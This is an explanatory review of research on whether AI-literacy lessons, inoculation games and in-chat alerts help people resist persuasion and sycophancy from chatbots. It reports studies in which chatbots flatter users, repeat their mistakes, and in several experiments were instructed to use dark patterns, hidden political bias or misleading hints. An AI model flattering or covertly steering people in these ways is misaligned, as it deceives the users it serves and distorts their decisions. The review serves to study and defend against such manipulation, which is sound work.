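Among those who refused to pay in the solicitation task, 15 of 31 in the tutorial group gave a reason related to the AI, compared with 8 of 22 in the video group. The published examples are about how the chatbot behaved, such as that it "kept repeating" or was vague, which a person could notice without knowing anything about reward models.

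*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing the effect of explaining only how models work. The researchers had 470 Americans with no special knowledge of AI watch one of three videos or none. Each video lasted less than five minutes and included the same introduction to how models learn from data. One then explained how a model generates text, another described what models are useful for, and the third presented them as companions. Participants then rated the extent to which language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired.

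The companion video made people attribute more of a mind to the models. The video about the mechanism had no detectable effect on this, although it did affect other attitudes. This counts somewhat against the second premise of the case for understanding, that knowing how a model works corrects people's picture of it. But with about 117 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.37 standard deviations or more.

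In a second experiment, 604 people used a language model's answers to look up facts, and those who had seen the same mechanism video were less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves. Perhaps an explanation helps people notice a model's mistakes even if it doesn't change how they picture the model. But nobody was trying to persuade the people in this experiment, and a persuasive argument may contain no contradictions for them to notice.

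### Warier or wiser?

Both the charity appeal and the solicitation were less persuasive after the tutorial. Fan and colleagues accept that they may have taught people to resist persuasion in general, which would be a drawback when an AI is encouraging them to exercise or give to a good cause. But the researchers also see signs that people became more discerning. Among people who paid, the tutorial group gave more to the charity than the video group ($72 against $63) and less to the solicitor ($43 against $61).

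These averages leave out everyone who gave nothing. With those people included, the tutorial group gave an average of about $50 to the charity and $11 to the solicitor, and the video group gave about $47 and $20. Fewer people gave to the charity after the tutorial, but it would not have lost money. Only 11 people in each group paid the solicitor, so chance could easily explain the difference in what the solicitor got. That makes these figures weak evidence that the tutorial made people more discerning.

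The hotel task is harder to classify. Fan and colleagues treat the hotel chatbot as ethical, but when they sorted its sentences by tactic, the most common were biased information and claims of scarcity. A guest who ignores a scarcity claim such as "only two rooms left" may therefore be choosing well. After the tutorial, people spent longer with this chatbot and chose its promoted hotel less often, yet rated it more persuasive and more truthful. The flattery banners had the opposite effect, lowering people's opinion of the chatbot without reliably reducing its influence. The "truthfulness" rating is a weak measure of truthfulness, since participants were rating whether they had enough information to decide.

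To measure discernment properly, researchers need to know which advice is good. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 Estonian students in their last year of school eight maths puzzles, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's answer. Four of the answers were wrong. Beforehand, 19 of the students spent about four minutes reading a text about ChatGPT. It explained that ChatGPT is a statistical model trained to predict the next piece of text, showed examples of its mistakes, and gave tips on using it. The other 17 read only a short general introduction.

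| | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General introduction | 80.9% | 55.9% | 25.0 |
| Lesson on ChatGPT | 63.2% | 48.7% | 14.5 |

The lesson didn't significantly reduce students' acceptance of wrong answers, but it did make them reject more correct ones. Puppart and Aru doubt that a general aversion to ChatGPT explains this, because it should have reduced acceptance of both wrong and correct answers. But both estimates did fall, and by the usual rule of thumb a study of this size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, so a general aversion fits the results fairly well. If anything, the students became less able to tell correct answers from wrong ones, though chance could explain that too.

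*Study published do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, a news item from the Paderborn University research project TRR 318, describes a similar finding by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau. People classified images with help from an AI whose advice got worse during the experiment. Urging people to be sceptical didn't improve their decisions and tended to make them worse.

Some lessons have done better. Researchers were studying them before ChatGPT existed, for example in Chiang and Yin's *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (2022). Puppart and Aru describe an experiment Chiang and Yin published in 2021, in which a short text reduced over-reliance by explaining that a model performs worse on data unlike what it has seen before. Puppart and Aru also cite a five-minute text by Morrill and Noetel that reduced both over-reliance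 and the rejection of good advice. Chiang and Yin's text told people when to distrust the model. Knowing that ChatGPT predicts the next word doesn't help a student tell its right answers from its wrong ones, because it produces both that way.

Practice may also matter. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied a two-hour workshop at a French school for pupils aged about 13 to 15. The pupils learned how language models produce text and why they fail, then practised writing requests and judging the answers. Two days later, 76 of them and 40 pupils who hadn't attended solved six science problems with a chatbot. The researchers suggested a request to type for each problem. Half of the suggested requests left out important information and tended to produce poor answers.

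Pupils who had attended accepted the poor requests less often than the others did (51.5% against 66.7%) and the good ones about as often (74.4% against 79.2%). The gap between good and poor was about 23 points for those who had attended and 12 for the others. This is the opposite of the pattern in Estonia, but the difference between the two groups' gaps wasn't statistically significant. After typing a poor request, pupils who had attended asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. They also judged the answers better and scored slightly higher.

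Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so a good science teacher could account for some of the difference. They also excluded 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. Still, the difference in follow-up questions was large, at 0.8 standard deviations. The Estonian students saw a fixed screenshot and could only accept or reject it, so they could not use their tips on asking better questions. A lesson may help people get better answers from a chatbot even if it doesn't help them much in judging bad answers.

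### Lessons about sycophancy

Clerc and colleagues deliberately left sycophancy out of their workshop. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) gave training on sycophancy to 60 people with little experience of chatbots. Participants ranked items by how useful they would be for surviving an imagined emergency, discussed their ranking with GPT-4o, and then submitted a final ranking. They did this twice before the training and twice after.

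All 60 participants watched a short video about AI that also explained sycophancy. Then 28 of them learned five general rules for writing clear requests. The other 32 learned more about how an AI's agreement can mislead them and five ways to counter it, such as leaving their assumptions out of a request, asking for criticism and asking for evidence.

Participants' first rankings contained about two items that the experts would have left out. For each additional wrong item, the chatbot's advice contained about 0.25 more wrong items. The more of a participant's errors the chatbot repeated, the worse the final ranking was. The special training didn't detectably reduce this repetition or improve the final rankings, but it did make the chatbot much less likely to put a wrong item in the exact position the participant had given it (odds ratio 0.26). This change may be partly a return to normal,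 because the specially trained group's initial advice had followed the order of their wrong items unusually closely.

For the bakery owner, this would be like getting a chatbot to stop repeating her sales forecast while its plans were still based on the same mistaken idea of who her customers are.

Both groups in Koyuturk and colleagues' experiment learned about sycophancy, so it tests whether extra training adds anything and doesn't show that learning about sycophancy is useless. Sixty participants is a small sample for that test, and we don't know how many of them followed the advice. The researchers plan to study which strategies people used and which helped.

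Their explanation for the repeated errors is also a reason to teach next-word prediction. They suggest that a model may repeat a user's items just because words already in the conversation become more likely to appear in the answer. A user who knows only about the training on ratings would look out for praise. If she also understood next-word prediction, she could see that the chatbot may repeat anything she types, and could ask for its ranking before giving her own. Before pasting in her plan, the bakery owner could ask what usually makes a bakery fail.

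### Feeling protected

A lesson could also affect how well people think they can resist persuasion. In *The Impact of Persuasion Literacy Training on Anthropomorphization, Privacy, and Self-Determined Interactions*, Markus, Baumann and colleagues (2025) developed two online lessons of about 25 minutes on voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa. One explained why people react to technology as if it were human, using research like Nass and Moon's. The other described the features that make assistants seem human and ways to recognise and resist persuasion. Neither lesson was about how developers train the assistants.

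After the lesson on human reactions, 36 students felt less sure that they could avoid an assistant's influence (down from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale). After the lesson on recognising persuasion, 34 other students felt better at recognising it (up from 3.0 to 3.4), but didn't feel any better at resisting or avoiding it. Both groups' trust in the assistants fell by between a third and half a point.

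Markus and colleagues had no comparison group, and students who answer the same questions before and after a lesson can easily tell which answers the lesson is meant to change. The study also had no assistant try to persuade the students. Those who felt better at recognising persuasion may have improved, or they may have gained the false sense of security that critics of such lessons worry about.

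Fan and colleagues found that chatbots persuaded fewer people in the tutorial group than in the video group, though the tutorial group was hardly more confident of noticing or preventing AI's influence. This is mildly reassuring, because the tutorial had not made people overconfident, which might have led them to stop checking.

| Study | What people learned | What researchers measured | Result |
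|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Training, tactics and AI's ability to persuade | Imaginary payments and hotel choices | Less persuasion overall |
| Chen and colleagues | How models generate text | Beliefs about models' minds; reliance on their answers | No detectable change in beliefs; less reliance on inconsistent answers |
| Puppart and Aru | How ChatGPT works, its mistakes, tips | Acceptance of right and wrong answers | No significant change for wrong answers; more right answers rejected |
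| Clerc and colleagues | How models work and fail, with practice | Requests, follow-up questions, judgement of answers | More follow-up questions and better judgement |
| Koyuturk and colleagues | Ways to counter sycophancy | Repeated errors and final rankings | No detectable change, except less copying of exact positions |
| Markus and colleagues | Why assistants seem human; how to resist them | Self-ratings | Less trust; mixed effects on confidence |

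### The missing experiment

None of these studies isolates the effect on persuasion of knowing how language models work. Researchers could isolate it by randomly assigning people to learn how developers train a model, the tactics of persuasion, both, or neither.

Everyone would play two 15-minute games, so that all four groups spent the same time and effort. The game about training would resemble LLMimic, but with examples about recipes or capital cities. The game about tactics would use human salespeople and never mention AI. Anyone not assigned one of these games would play a game about another subject in its place, such as weather forecasting.

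Suppose a chatbot makes a bad offer that half of people would accept if they hadn't played a game first. The table uses invented figures to show how many people in each group would accept it under different explanations of LLMimic's effect.

| Explanation | Neither | Training only | Tactics only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding protects people by itself | 50% | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| Knowing the tactics protects people | 50% | 50% | 40% | 40% |
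| People need both | 50% | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| Any absorbing game makes people more alert | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Fan and colleagues compared a group like the one in the last column with a group that watched a passive video, so their result is consistent with every row. In the bottom row, even the group that learned neither subject accepts the offer less often, because its members also played absorbing games. Adding a fifth group that only watched videos would show whether the games had this effect.

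The game about training should explain that raters choose the answers they prefer, but not that chatbots therefore flatter people. That would add a warning, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the explanation or the warning had worked. Players would have to draw the conclusion about flattery themselves, because the claim that learning about training helps assumes they can. Afterwards, the researchers could ask players whether they had thought of it during the conversation, and use a proper test to check what they had learned.

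Participants should also have something to lose. The chatbot could offer to invest part of a real bonus. Half of the offers would be good and half bad, with enough information for a careful person to tell them apart. If the lesson produced only resistance, people would invest less in both kinds. Another task would need to involve flattery, since Fan and colleagues did not test whether a chatbot's praise changed people's opinion of their own work. Some participants should use the chatbot weeks after the lesson instead of minutes, because the bakery owner probably learned about training on ratings long before she wrote her plan.

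About 1,400 people would be enough to detect a reduction in persuasion of 0.15 standard deviations from each lesson, half of what Fan and colleagues' odds ratio implies. The same people can be used to test both lessons, because each test compares the half who received that lesson with the half who didn't. It would take about four times as many people to detect an extra benefit of the same size from combining the lessons, or to detect that a lesson reduced persuasion by bad offers 0.15 standard deviations more than persuasion by good ones.

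## Does practice in spotting manipulation carry over to chatbots?

Practice lets people meet a mild version of a chatbot's manipulation and learn to rebut it, rather than only being told how a chatbot might mislead them. The bakery owner might read a chatbot's praise for a hopeless business plan, work out why the praise is worthless, and be better prepared when the chatbot praises her own plan. Psychologists call this inoculation and have tested it mostly on propaganda and fake news.

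### A weakened dose

The psychologist William McGuire proposed inoculation theory in 1961, by analogy with vaccines, which give the body a weak form of a virus so that it can build defences before it meets the real one. His early experiments used beliefs that hardly anyone questions, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. Someone who has never heard an argument against brushing has no answer ready when she first hears one.

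Inoculation first makes people realise that their belief is open to attack, which the theory calls "threat". A warning is usually enough to do this. People then see a weak version of the attack, such as a claim that brushing wears away tooth enamel, along with a rebuttal. According to *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory*, people need to feel some threat before they start building defences, but more threat doesn't necessarily produce more resistance.

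McGuire compared inoculation with a "supportive" defence, which only gives people more reasons for what they already believe. Komissarov (2026) recounts in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* that McGuire found supportive defences weaker, as did John Banas and Stephen Rains in a 2010 meta-analysis. Banas and Rains also found that inoculation helps people resist arguments not mentioned in the rebuttal. This would matter a lot for chatbots, since nobody can rebut in advance everything a chatbot might say.

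*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, distinguishes inoculation against a single false claim from inoculation against a technique, such as appealing to emotion, that can be used on any subject. It also distinguishes passive inoculation, which gives people a rebuttal, from active inoculation, in which they come up with their own.

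*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) describes five short videos about manipulation techniques, which people watch passively. In a field test, 90-second videos ran as YouTube advertisements and reached about 5.4 million users at roughly five cents a view. Komissarov reports that people who watched them became better at identifying manipulative content.

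In the online game *Bad News*, the player takes an active part by running a fake news operation. The player tries to win followers and credibility with six techniques: discrediting opponents, emotional language, polarising groups, impersonation, conspiracy theories and trolling. Over a million people have played it.

Orchinik and Rand's warning about political chatbots reduced persuasion, even though it only alerted people to the threat and included no weakened example of the attack or rebuttal. Inoculation is therefore worth the extra effort only if it reduces persuasion more than a few sentences of warning do.

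### Better judgement or more doubt?

In the usual test of the game *Bad News*, people rate a set of headlines or posts, play the game and rate again. They tend to find fake items less believable afterwards. In *Good News about Bad News*, Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2020) compared 196 people who played either *Bad News* or an unrelated game. They found that *Bad News* made people better at spotting manipulation techniques in 18 fake headlines and more confident in their judgements.

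But people who have learned to doubt everything will also rate fake headlines as less believable. To separate discernment from general doubt, researchers borrow a method that engineers and psychologists developed for radar operators, who had to tell aircraft from static. In its simplest form, it measures discernment as

$$d' = z(\text{share of true items accepted}) - z(\text{share of false items accepted})$$

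where z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve.

Suppose people accept 97% of true headlines and 50% of false ones before the game, and 92% and 31% afterwards. They are no better at telling true from false, because d′, which measures that ability, is about 1.9 both times. The gap between the two acceptance rates has grown from 47 points to 61 only because people have become more reluctant to believe headlines in general. Acceptance of true headlines fell less because nearly everyone was sure of them to begin with.

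In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) applied a more flexible version of this method to five earlier studies. Where the true and fake items were comparable, *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*, made people more likely to call any item false but no better at telling true items from fake ones. In the data from Basol and colleagues, doubt rose by 0.47 standard deviations and discernment by 0.09, which was not statistically significant. If the game raised people's confidence without improving their judgement, it may have given them the false security that critics of AI lessons worry about.

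Four teams of students then repeated Basol and colleagues' experiment with more true posts. Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023) report in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* that playing the game reduced belief in true posts as much, or almost as much, as in false ones.

One exception was an experiment on 1,002 people in India, in which discernment improved by 0.45 standard deviations. But everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, and the later set may have been easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, gave the same headlines to 150 Indians and swapped the two sets for half of them. The improvement disappeared, and this time people didn't become more doubtful either.

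The proponents replied with a much larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people. They found that both games and videos made people better at telling reliable news from unreliable news without making them more doubtful in general.

Stafford finds this persuasive but not decisive in *Helping people spot misinformation*, because all the data come from the research group's own experiments. If those experiments share a flaw, such as fake items that are too obviously fake, adding more experiments like them doesn't help. This worry is realistic because, as *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* notes, researchers had mostly tested such training on posts they wrote themselves to display the techniques. People could become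 very good at spotting those posts without becoming any better at judging real news.

Another analysis, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, directly contradicts Simchon and colleagues. It pools individual data from 30 experiments with 30,530 people and concludes that inoculation made people stricter but no more discerning. A widely cited 2023 meta-analysis can't settle the matter because Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2025) raise serious doubts about its methods in *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation*.

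Practice probably produces a small but real improvement in spotting manipulation, at least in material that resembles the training. Feedback might make the improvement more reliable. Seabrooke and colleagues list an experiment by Leder and colleagues on 2,558 people, some of whom played the game and also did exercises that told them whether their answers were right. This group's discernment improved by only 0.06 standard deviations, but their general doubt increased less than half as much as it did among people who only played the game.

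### Spotting a trick and knowing what is true

Learning to spot a manipulation technique may not make people better at judging what is true. In *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*, Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues (2024) tested a video about emotional manipulation in five studies with 7,286 people. They used headlines based on real stories, some true and some false, and varied whether the wording was emotionally manipulative. The video helped people recognise the manipulative wording, but it didn't help them tell true headlines from false ones. True stories can use emotional language too, so such language is weak evidence that a headline is false.

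When Pennycook and colleagues added a prompt that drew people's attention to accuracy, truth discernment did improve, because people believed more of the true headlines. Something similar may explain why, in the analysis of 30 experiments, paying people for correct answers improved their discernment without making them stricter. People often seem able to judge better than they do.

The benefits also fade. *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* reports that researchers could still detect the effects of *Bad News* 13 weeks later, but only if players had regular reminders or "booster shots". So a single session before someone's first chat is unlikely to protect them for long.

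### Showing people that they can be fooled

People who think that only others fall for manipulation have little reason to use their training. Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues (2002) tried to address this problem in *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability*. They taught students to distinguish advertisements that rely on a genuine expert from those that rely on a fake one, such as a model dressed as a stockbroker. After the training, students found the fake experts less persuasive and the genuine ones more persuasive, so they had learned to tell the two apart rather than to resist all advertisements.

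In a further experiment, Sagarin and colleagues varied how they told students that they were vulnerable. They told some students only that anyone can be fooled. They had others judge an advertisement first, then pointed out that if they had found it convincing, a fake expert had fooled them. The training worked best for students who had learned from their own answers that they were vulnerable.

The unsuccessful video about flattery in Ye, Kraut and Rathje's experiments showed an AI validating other people. Sagarin and colleagues' approach would instead start with something the viewer had just believed.

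Flattery is an awkward case for inoculation, though. McGuire's method protects a belief from attack, but a chatbot that calls the bakery plan brilliant isn't attacking anything the plan's owner believes. She needs to protect her uncertainty about whether the plan is good. Someone can also expose a fake stockbroker by checking his credentials, whereas a chatbot's praise for a good plan may read exactly like its praise for a bad one. If it does, training can't teach her to recognize flattery by its wording and would have to teach her a way to test whether the praise is deserved.

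For example, she could show the chatbot her plan and, after reading its reply, write down how likely she thinks the bakery is to succeed. A trainer would then show her its replies to five copies of the plan with serious faults added, such as doubled rent or no money for staff. If it praised four of the five, she would learn that its praise of her own plan told her very little. Suppose she was 60% sure of the plan at the start, and the chatbot praises 90% of good plans and 80% of bad ones. Its praise should then raise her confidence to only 63%. Five copies give only a very rough estimate of how often the chatbot praises bad plans, but a general warning doesn't provide any estimate.

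The training should also include replies in which the praise is deserved, just as Sagarin and colleagues included genuine experts. Otherwise she might learn to ignore all encouragement and abandon a good bakery.

### From headlines to conversations

People who judge headlines in an experiment know they are supposed to judge them. In a chat, manipulative messages come mixed with helpful ones, and the user is busy with something else.

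The techniques differ as well. *Bad News* players learn to recognise trolling, impersonation and emotional language, but in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, chatbots persuaded most when they supplied a lot of facts. A player could check such a chatbot's messages for every technique she had learned and find none. Fan and colleagues' tutorial was closer to chatbot persuasion, since its players wrote persuasive messages in the role of a language model, but it combined this exercise with lessons on how such models are trained.

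Komissarov proposes building AI literacy on inoculation, an idea that grew out of courses Komissarov taught with an AI voice agent. The central skill is deciding whether to accept an AI's answer, check it or ask a human expert. Students are supposed to start enthusiastic, get caught out by an AI's mistakes or flattery while little is at stake, and learn to adjust their trust to the task. Komissarov argues that instruction can't replace the experience of being fooled, because telling students that AI makes things up is only a "supportive defence", which gives them information without exposing them to a mild form of the threat.

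That stretches McGuire's term. A supportive defence of toothbrushing gives people more reasons to brush, whereas telling students that AI makes things up is closer to a warning, and warnings alone have reduced persuasion in many experiments. Komissarov acknowledges that the approach differs from ordinary inoculation, because a chatbot may distort someone's view without anyone intending it and students are learning a skill rather than defending an existing belief. Komissarov describes the use of inoculation against AI as untested, and offers only informal observations of students, with no measure of resistance to a persuasive chatbot.

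*AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) used a chatbot to rebut false claims rather than to make them. The experiment involved 5,432 registered American voters just before the 2024 presidential election. GPT-4o wrote rebuttals of rumours about either non-citizens voting or errors in the voter rolls. Some voters read the rebuttals as an article, others discussed them with a chatbot, and a control group got material on a neutral topic. Everyone then read two short published articles that made the false claims.

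The rebuttals reduced belief in the rumours by 0.32 points on a scale from 0 to 10. When 4,385 of the voters answered again after the election, the reduction was 0.20 points, so more than a third of the effect had faded in at most about three weeks. Articles and chatbots worked about equally well, but a modest difference can't be ruled out because too few people read the articles.

Belief in the other set of rumours, which the rebuttals hadn't covered, also fell, by 0.48 points. Linegar and colleagues see this as a sign of broader resistance. It could be, but all the rumours were about elections being unreliable, and people who come to trust elections more will naturally reject them. The experiment would need some true reports of election problems to show whether people had become more discerning. It also provides little evidence about how the same voters would respond to a chatbot that argued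 for the rumours and answered their objections.

### Help during the chat

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) did measure resistance to a chatbot set up to steer people. The researchers had 150 Americans plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. They instructed it to use a "dark pattern", a design trick that pushes users towards something they might not otherwise choose, in 10 of its 28 messages. In these messages, it flattered participants, favoured a brand, claimed human experiences, slipped in topics they hadn't raised or gave harmful advice. After each one, participants could follow its suggestion or not, and they could flag any message in the conversation that looked manipulative.

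Two groups read a briefing on the five tricks beforehand, and one of them also wrote an example. Two other groups had no briefing but saw a cartoon dog beside the chat. When a separate AI detected a trick, the dog barked, named the suspected trick and asked a question about the message. One of these groups could dismiss the question, while the other had to write an answer before continuing.

| Help (30 people per group) | Suggestions followed | Manipulative messages flagged |
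|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing an example | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Alert that people could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Alert that people had to answer | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the alert that people could dismiss significantly reduced compliance (p = .004). The effect of each briefing was not quite significant after correcting for multiple comparisons (p = .073).

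That is very weak evidence that the briefings failed, because the experiment was small. With 30 people per group, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations, by the usual rule of thumb, and both briefings reduced compliance by about 0.6. Comparing the two briefed groups combined with the control group gives a p-value of roughly .004. Poonsiriwong and colleagues didn't plan that comparison, so it calls for some caution, but preparation probably did help. Writing an example, the part that most resembled practice, added almost nothing to the effect.

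The briefings were also tested under easy conditions, because people read about exactly the tricks they were about to see. We can't tell from the results whether practice on fake news would help with a chatbot, or whether a briefing would still work a month later.

The dismissible alert reduced compliance most, yet people who saw it flagged hardly more messages than people who had no help, and 80% of all participants flagged nothing. Perhaps they didn't bother to flag a message when the alert had already warned them. But people may also become more careful without deciding that a message is manipulative, in which case they don't have to recognise every trick to resist it.

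The alerts may have made people wary of the chatbot in general. The dog barked at nearly half of the chatbot's messages, and judging by the researchers' script, about a third of the alerts were false alarms. But the hotel choices are some evidence that people were also choosing better. The chatbot recommended a hotel that cost more and had worse ratings than a nearby alternative, and participants could check both facts. Half of the control group chose it, compared with 13% of those with the dismissible alert. Nobody had to pay for the room, though, so people may have checked less than they would on a real trip.

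People followed the chatbot's suggestions most often when it flattered them. Across all the groups, they followed 77% of the suggestions that came with flattery and flagged only 4% of the flattering messages. We can't tell how much the flattery contributed, because a suggestion that came with a compliment about someone's taste might also have been a good one. To find out, the researchers would have to make the same suggestions to some people without the compliments.

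## Do experts resist better than lay people?

A short lesson may teach too little to protect people. If understanding does protect them, the effect should be clearest in those who have had years to learn. But an "expert" could be someone who builds language models, someone who knows the topic under discussion, or someone who just uses chatbots a lot. If the bakery owner showed the chatbot's praise to an AI engineer, a baker with thirty years' experience, or a friend who asks ChatGPT about everything, each would draw on different knowledge to judge it.

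Very few studies have compared how well AI specialists and lay people resist persuasion by AI. Most of the evidence comes from studies in which people rate their own knowledge of AI, or from tasks in which they follow or reject an AI's advice.

### Specialists at a quiz

Wilczyński, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and Biecek (2024), in *Resistance Against Manipulative AI*, came closest to a direct comparison. They set up a quiz game at two Polish events, a machine-learning conference and a mathematics day attended mainly by high-school students. Players could ask for hints, which the language model Llama-2-70B had written in advance, and they knew some were misleading. When players answered without a hint, the game sometimes asked whether they were sure and showed a hint for a different answer.

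Players followed 459 of the 1,373 misleading hints they saw, or about a third. The rates at which conference visitors and mathematics visitors rejected misleading hints differed by about six percentage points, which chance could easily explain. But conference visitors played only 48 of the 314 games. If each game counts as one person, the study could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so the specialists may have had a moderate advantage that it missed.

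Everyone in the game was also warned that hints could mislead. A large part of what specialists know and lay people don't is probably that a fluent, confident answer may be false, so the warning could have removed much of the specialists' advantage.

Players who had seen more truthful hints were worse at rejecting misleading ones. Wilczyński and colleagues take this as a sign that good experiences with an AI make people trust it. But the pattern could also come from the rules of the game. If a player had already chosen the right answer, any hint for a different answer had to be wrong, so players who knew more answers saw more misleading hints. They may have rejected those hints because they knew the answers.

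### People who say they know about AI

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is sometimes cited as evidence that knowing about AI protects people from its persuasion. In the study, 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, talked to a version of GPT-3.5 with hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral. They discussed two obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. They also played a mayor dividing a budget between education, welfare, public safety and veterans. The biased chatbots swayed people in both tasks. For example, Democrats who consulted the conservative chatbot cut education's share by 5.7 points and raised the veterans' share by 5.5.

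Afterwards, participants rated their knowledge of AI, and 120 said they knew more than most people. Fisher and colleagues report that this knowledge slightly reduced the effect of the bias. They ran four tests on opinions and eight on budgets. One of the twelve was significant, for Democrats discussing topics that conservatives tend to support (p = .01), and two more were nearly significant. If the tests were independent, there would be about an 11% chance of getting at least one p-value that low by chance alone.

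A worse problem is that Fisher and colleagues entered knowledge as a control variable, as Cheng and colleagues did with familiarity in their experiments on flattery. A control variable adds the same amount to a knowledgeable person's predicted opinion change whichever chatbot they used, so the analysis couldn't show whether the chatbots moved knowledgeable people less. The table shows what the significant result implies for those Democrats. The numbers are regression coefficients relative to a less knowledgeable person who used the neutral chatbot, and negative numbers are shifts in the liberal direction.

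| Chatbot | Says she knows less about AI | Says she knows more about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | −0.88 | −1.67 |
| Neutral | 0 | −0.79 |
| Conservative | +1.03 | +0.24 |

The people in the right-hand column look more resistant to the conservative chatbot, but they also moved further towards the liberal one. The gap between the two biased chatbots is 1.91 in both columns, and the analysis would have made the gaps equal whatever the data were. The analysis shows only that Democrats who claimed to know more about AI moved in a more liberal direction.

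The same problem makes the other results uninformative. Suppose that knowledge halved the effect of both biased chatbots. Shifts towards the liberal chatbot would be less negative and shifts towards the conservative one less positive, and the two changes would roughly cancel out. The coefficient for knowledge would then be close to zero, as it was in two of the other three tests on opinions. Fisher and colleagues also conclude that noticing the bias didn't help the 54% of biased-chatbot users who noticed it. They tested this in the same way, so noticing may have helped a great deal or not at all. Anyone with the data could check by running the comparison separately for each chatbot.

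### Why self-ratings are weak evidence

Even with the right analysis, a link between self-rated knowledge and resistance would be hard to interpret. In Fisher and colleagues' study, the Democrats who claimed more knowledge were about six years younger on average, and the Republicans who claimed more knowledge were better educated and mostly men. Any of these differences could affect how people respond to a chatbot. People also rated their knowledge after the conversations, so someone who felt the chatbot had just taught her a lot might have rated herself lower.

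People's ratings of their own AI skills may be only weakly related to their actual skills. In a study of French pupils, Clerc and colleagues found that these ratings predicted neither how the pupils handled the chatbot nor how well they did on the science problems.

A poor measure can also hide a real benefit. Suppose that true knowledge of AI correlates at 0.3 with resistance to persuasion, and that people's ratings of their knowledge correlate at 0.3 with the truth. If the ratings are related to resistance only through true knowledge, they will correlate with it at

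$$0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$$

A study would need about 970 people to have a good chance of detecting that. So a finding of no link between self-rated AI knowledge and resistance, like Fan and colleagues', doesn't show that understanding AI gives no protection.

Measures of AI literacy can be crude. In the Talk2AI project (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026, *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*), 770 Italian adults had four weekly conversations with one of four language models about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. The researchers measured AI literacy with one yes-or-no question, about whether people were already familiar with models like ChatGPT. By spring 2025, an engineer and someone who had used ChatGPT once would probably both have answered yes.

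Carrillo and colleagues found that trust in language models best predicted how much people said their opinion had changed. They also single out agreeableness, extraversion and enjoyment of hard thinking, but not familiarity with AI. If trust makes people persuadable, knowledge could still protect them by lowering their trust. But the researchers asked people how far the conversation had changed their views, rather than comparing ratings of the same opinion before and after. People who trust chatbots may just be more willing to say that one influenced them. Carrillo and colleagues accept that the answers reflect a sense of having been influenced, and people's conviction in their original arguments mostly didn't change.

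### What training in AI teaches people to notice

In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) compared 96 American students taking a university course in AI with 83 people of similar age and education who knew nothing about AI or programming. They used a knowledge test to check that the groups differed. Everyone watched videos of three robots fetching supplies across a field of boulders and lava. The robots moved identically and differed only in how they explained their moves. One gave reasons in plain English, one just announced each move, and one displayed rows of unlabelled numbers.

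The numbers were the software's estimates of how good each possible move was. Participants didn't know this, and nothing showed which number belonged to which move. Even so, the AI students' odds of giving the robot with the numbers a higher ranking were about twice those of the other participants. The students also considered it more intelligent than the robot that announced its moves, while people without an AI background showed no such preference. Ehsan and colleagues conclude that both groups put unwarranted faith in numbers, but that the AI students were more inclined to over-trust them.

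The students had learned that such numbers drive a machine's decisions, so they may have assumed these were meaningful. An AI engineer could make a similar mistake with a chatbot that recommends a bakery and says it is "87% confident". But Ehsan and colleagues measured what people thought of the robots, and none of the robots tried to change anyone's mind.

Knowing some machine learning doesn't seem to make flattery obvious either. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) had 24 students who knew the basics of machine learning repair two faulty prediction programs with the help of two chatbots. One chatbot endorsed the students' misconceptions and the other corrected them. Students relied on bad advice more often with the agreeable chatbot and produced worse programs, yet 71% noticed no difference between the two chatbots. The students were all novices, so the study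 can't show whether experts would have resisted better. A specialist would probably have done better on this task, but perhaps only because it was about machine learning.

### People who use AI a lot

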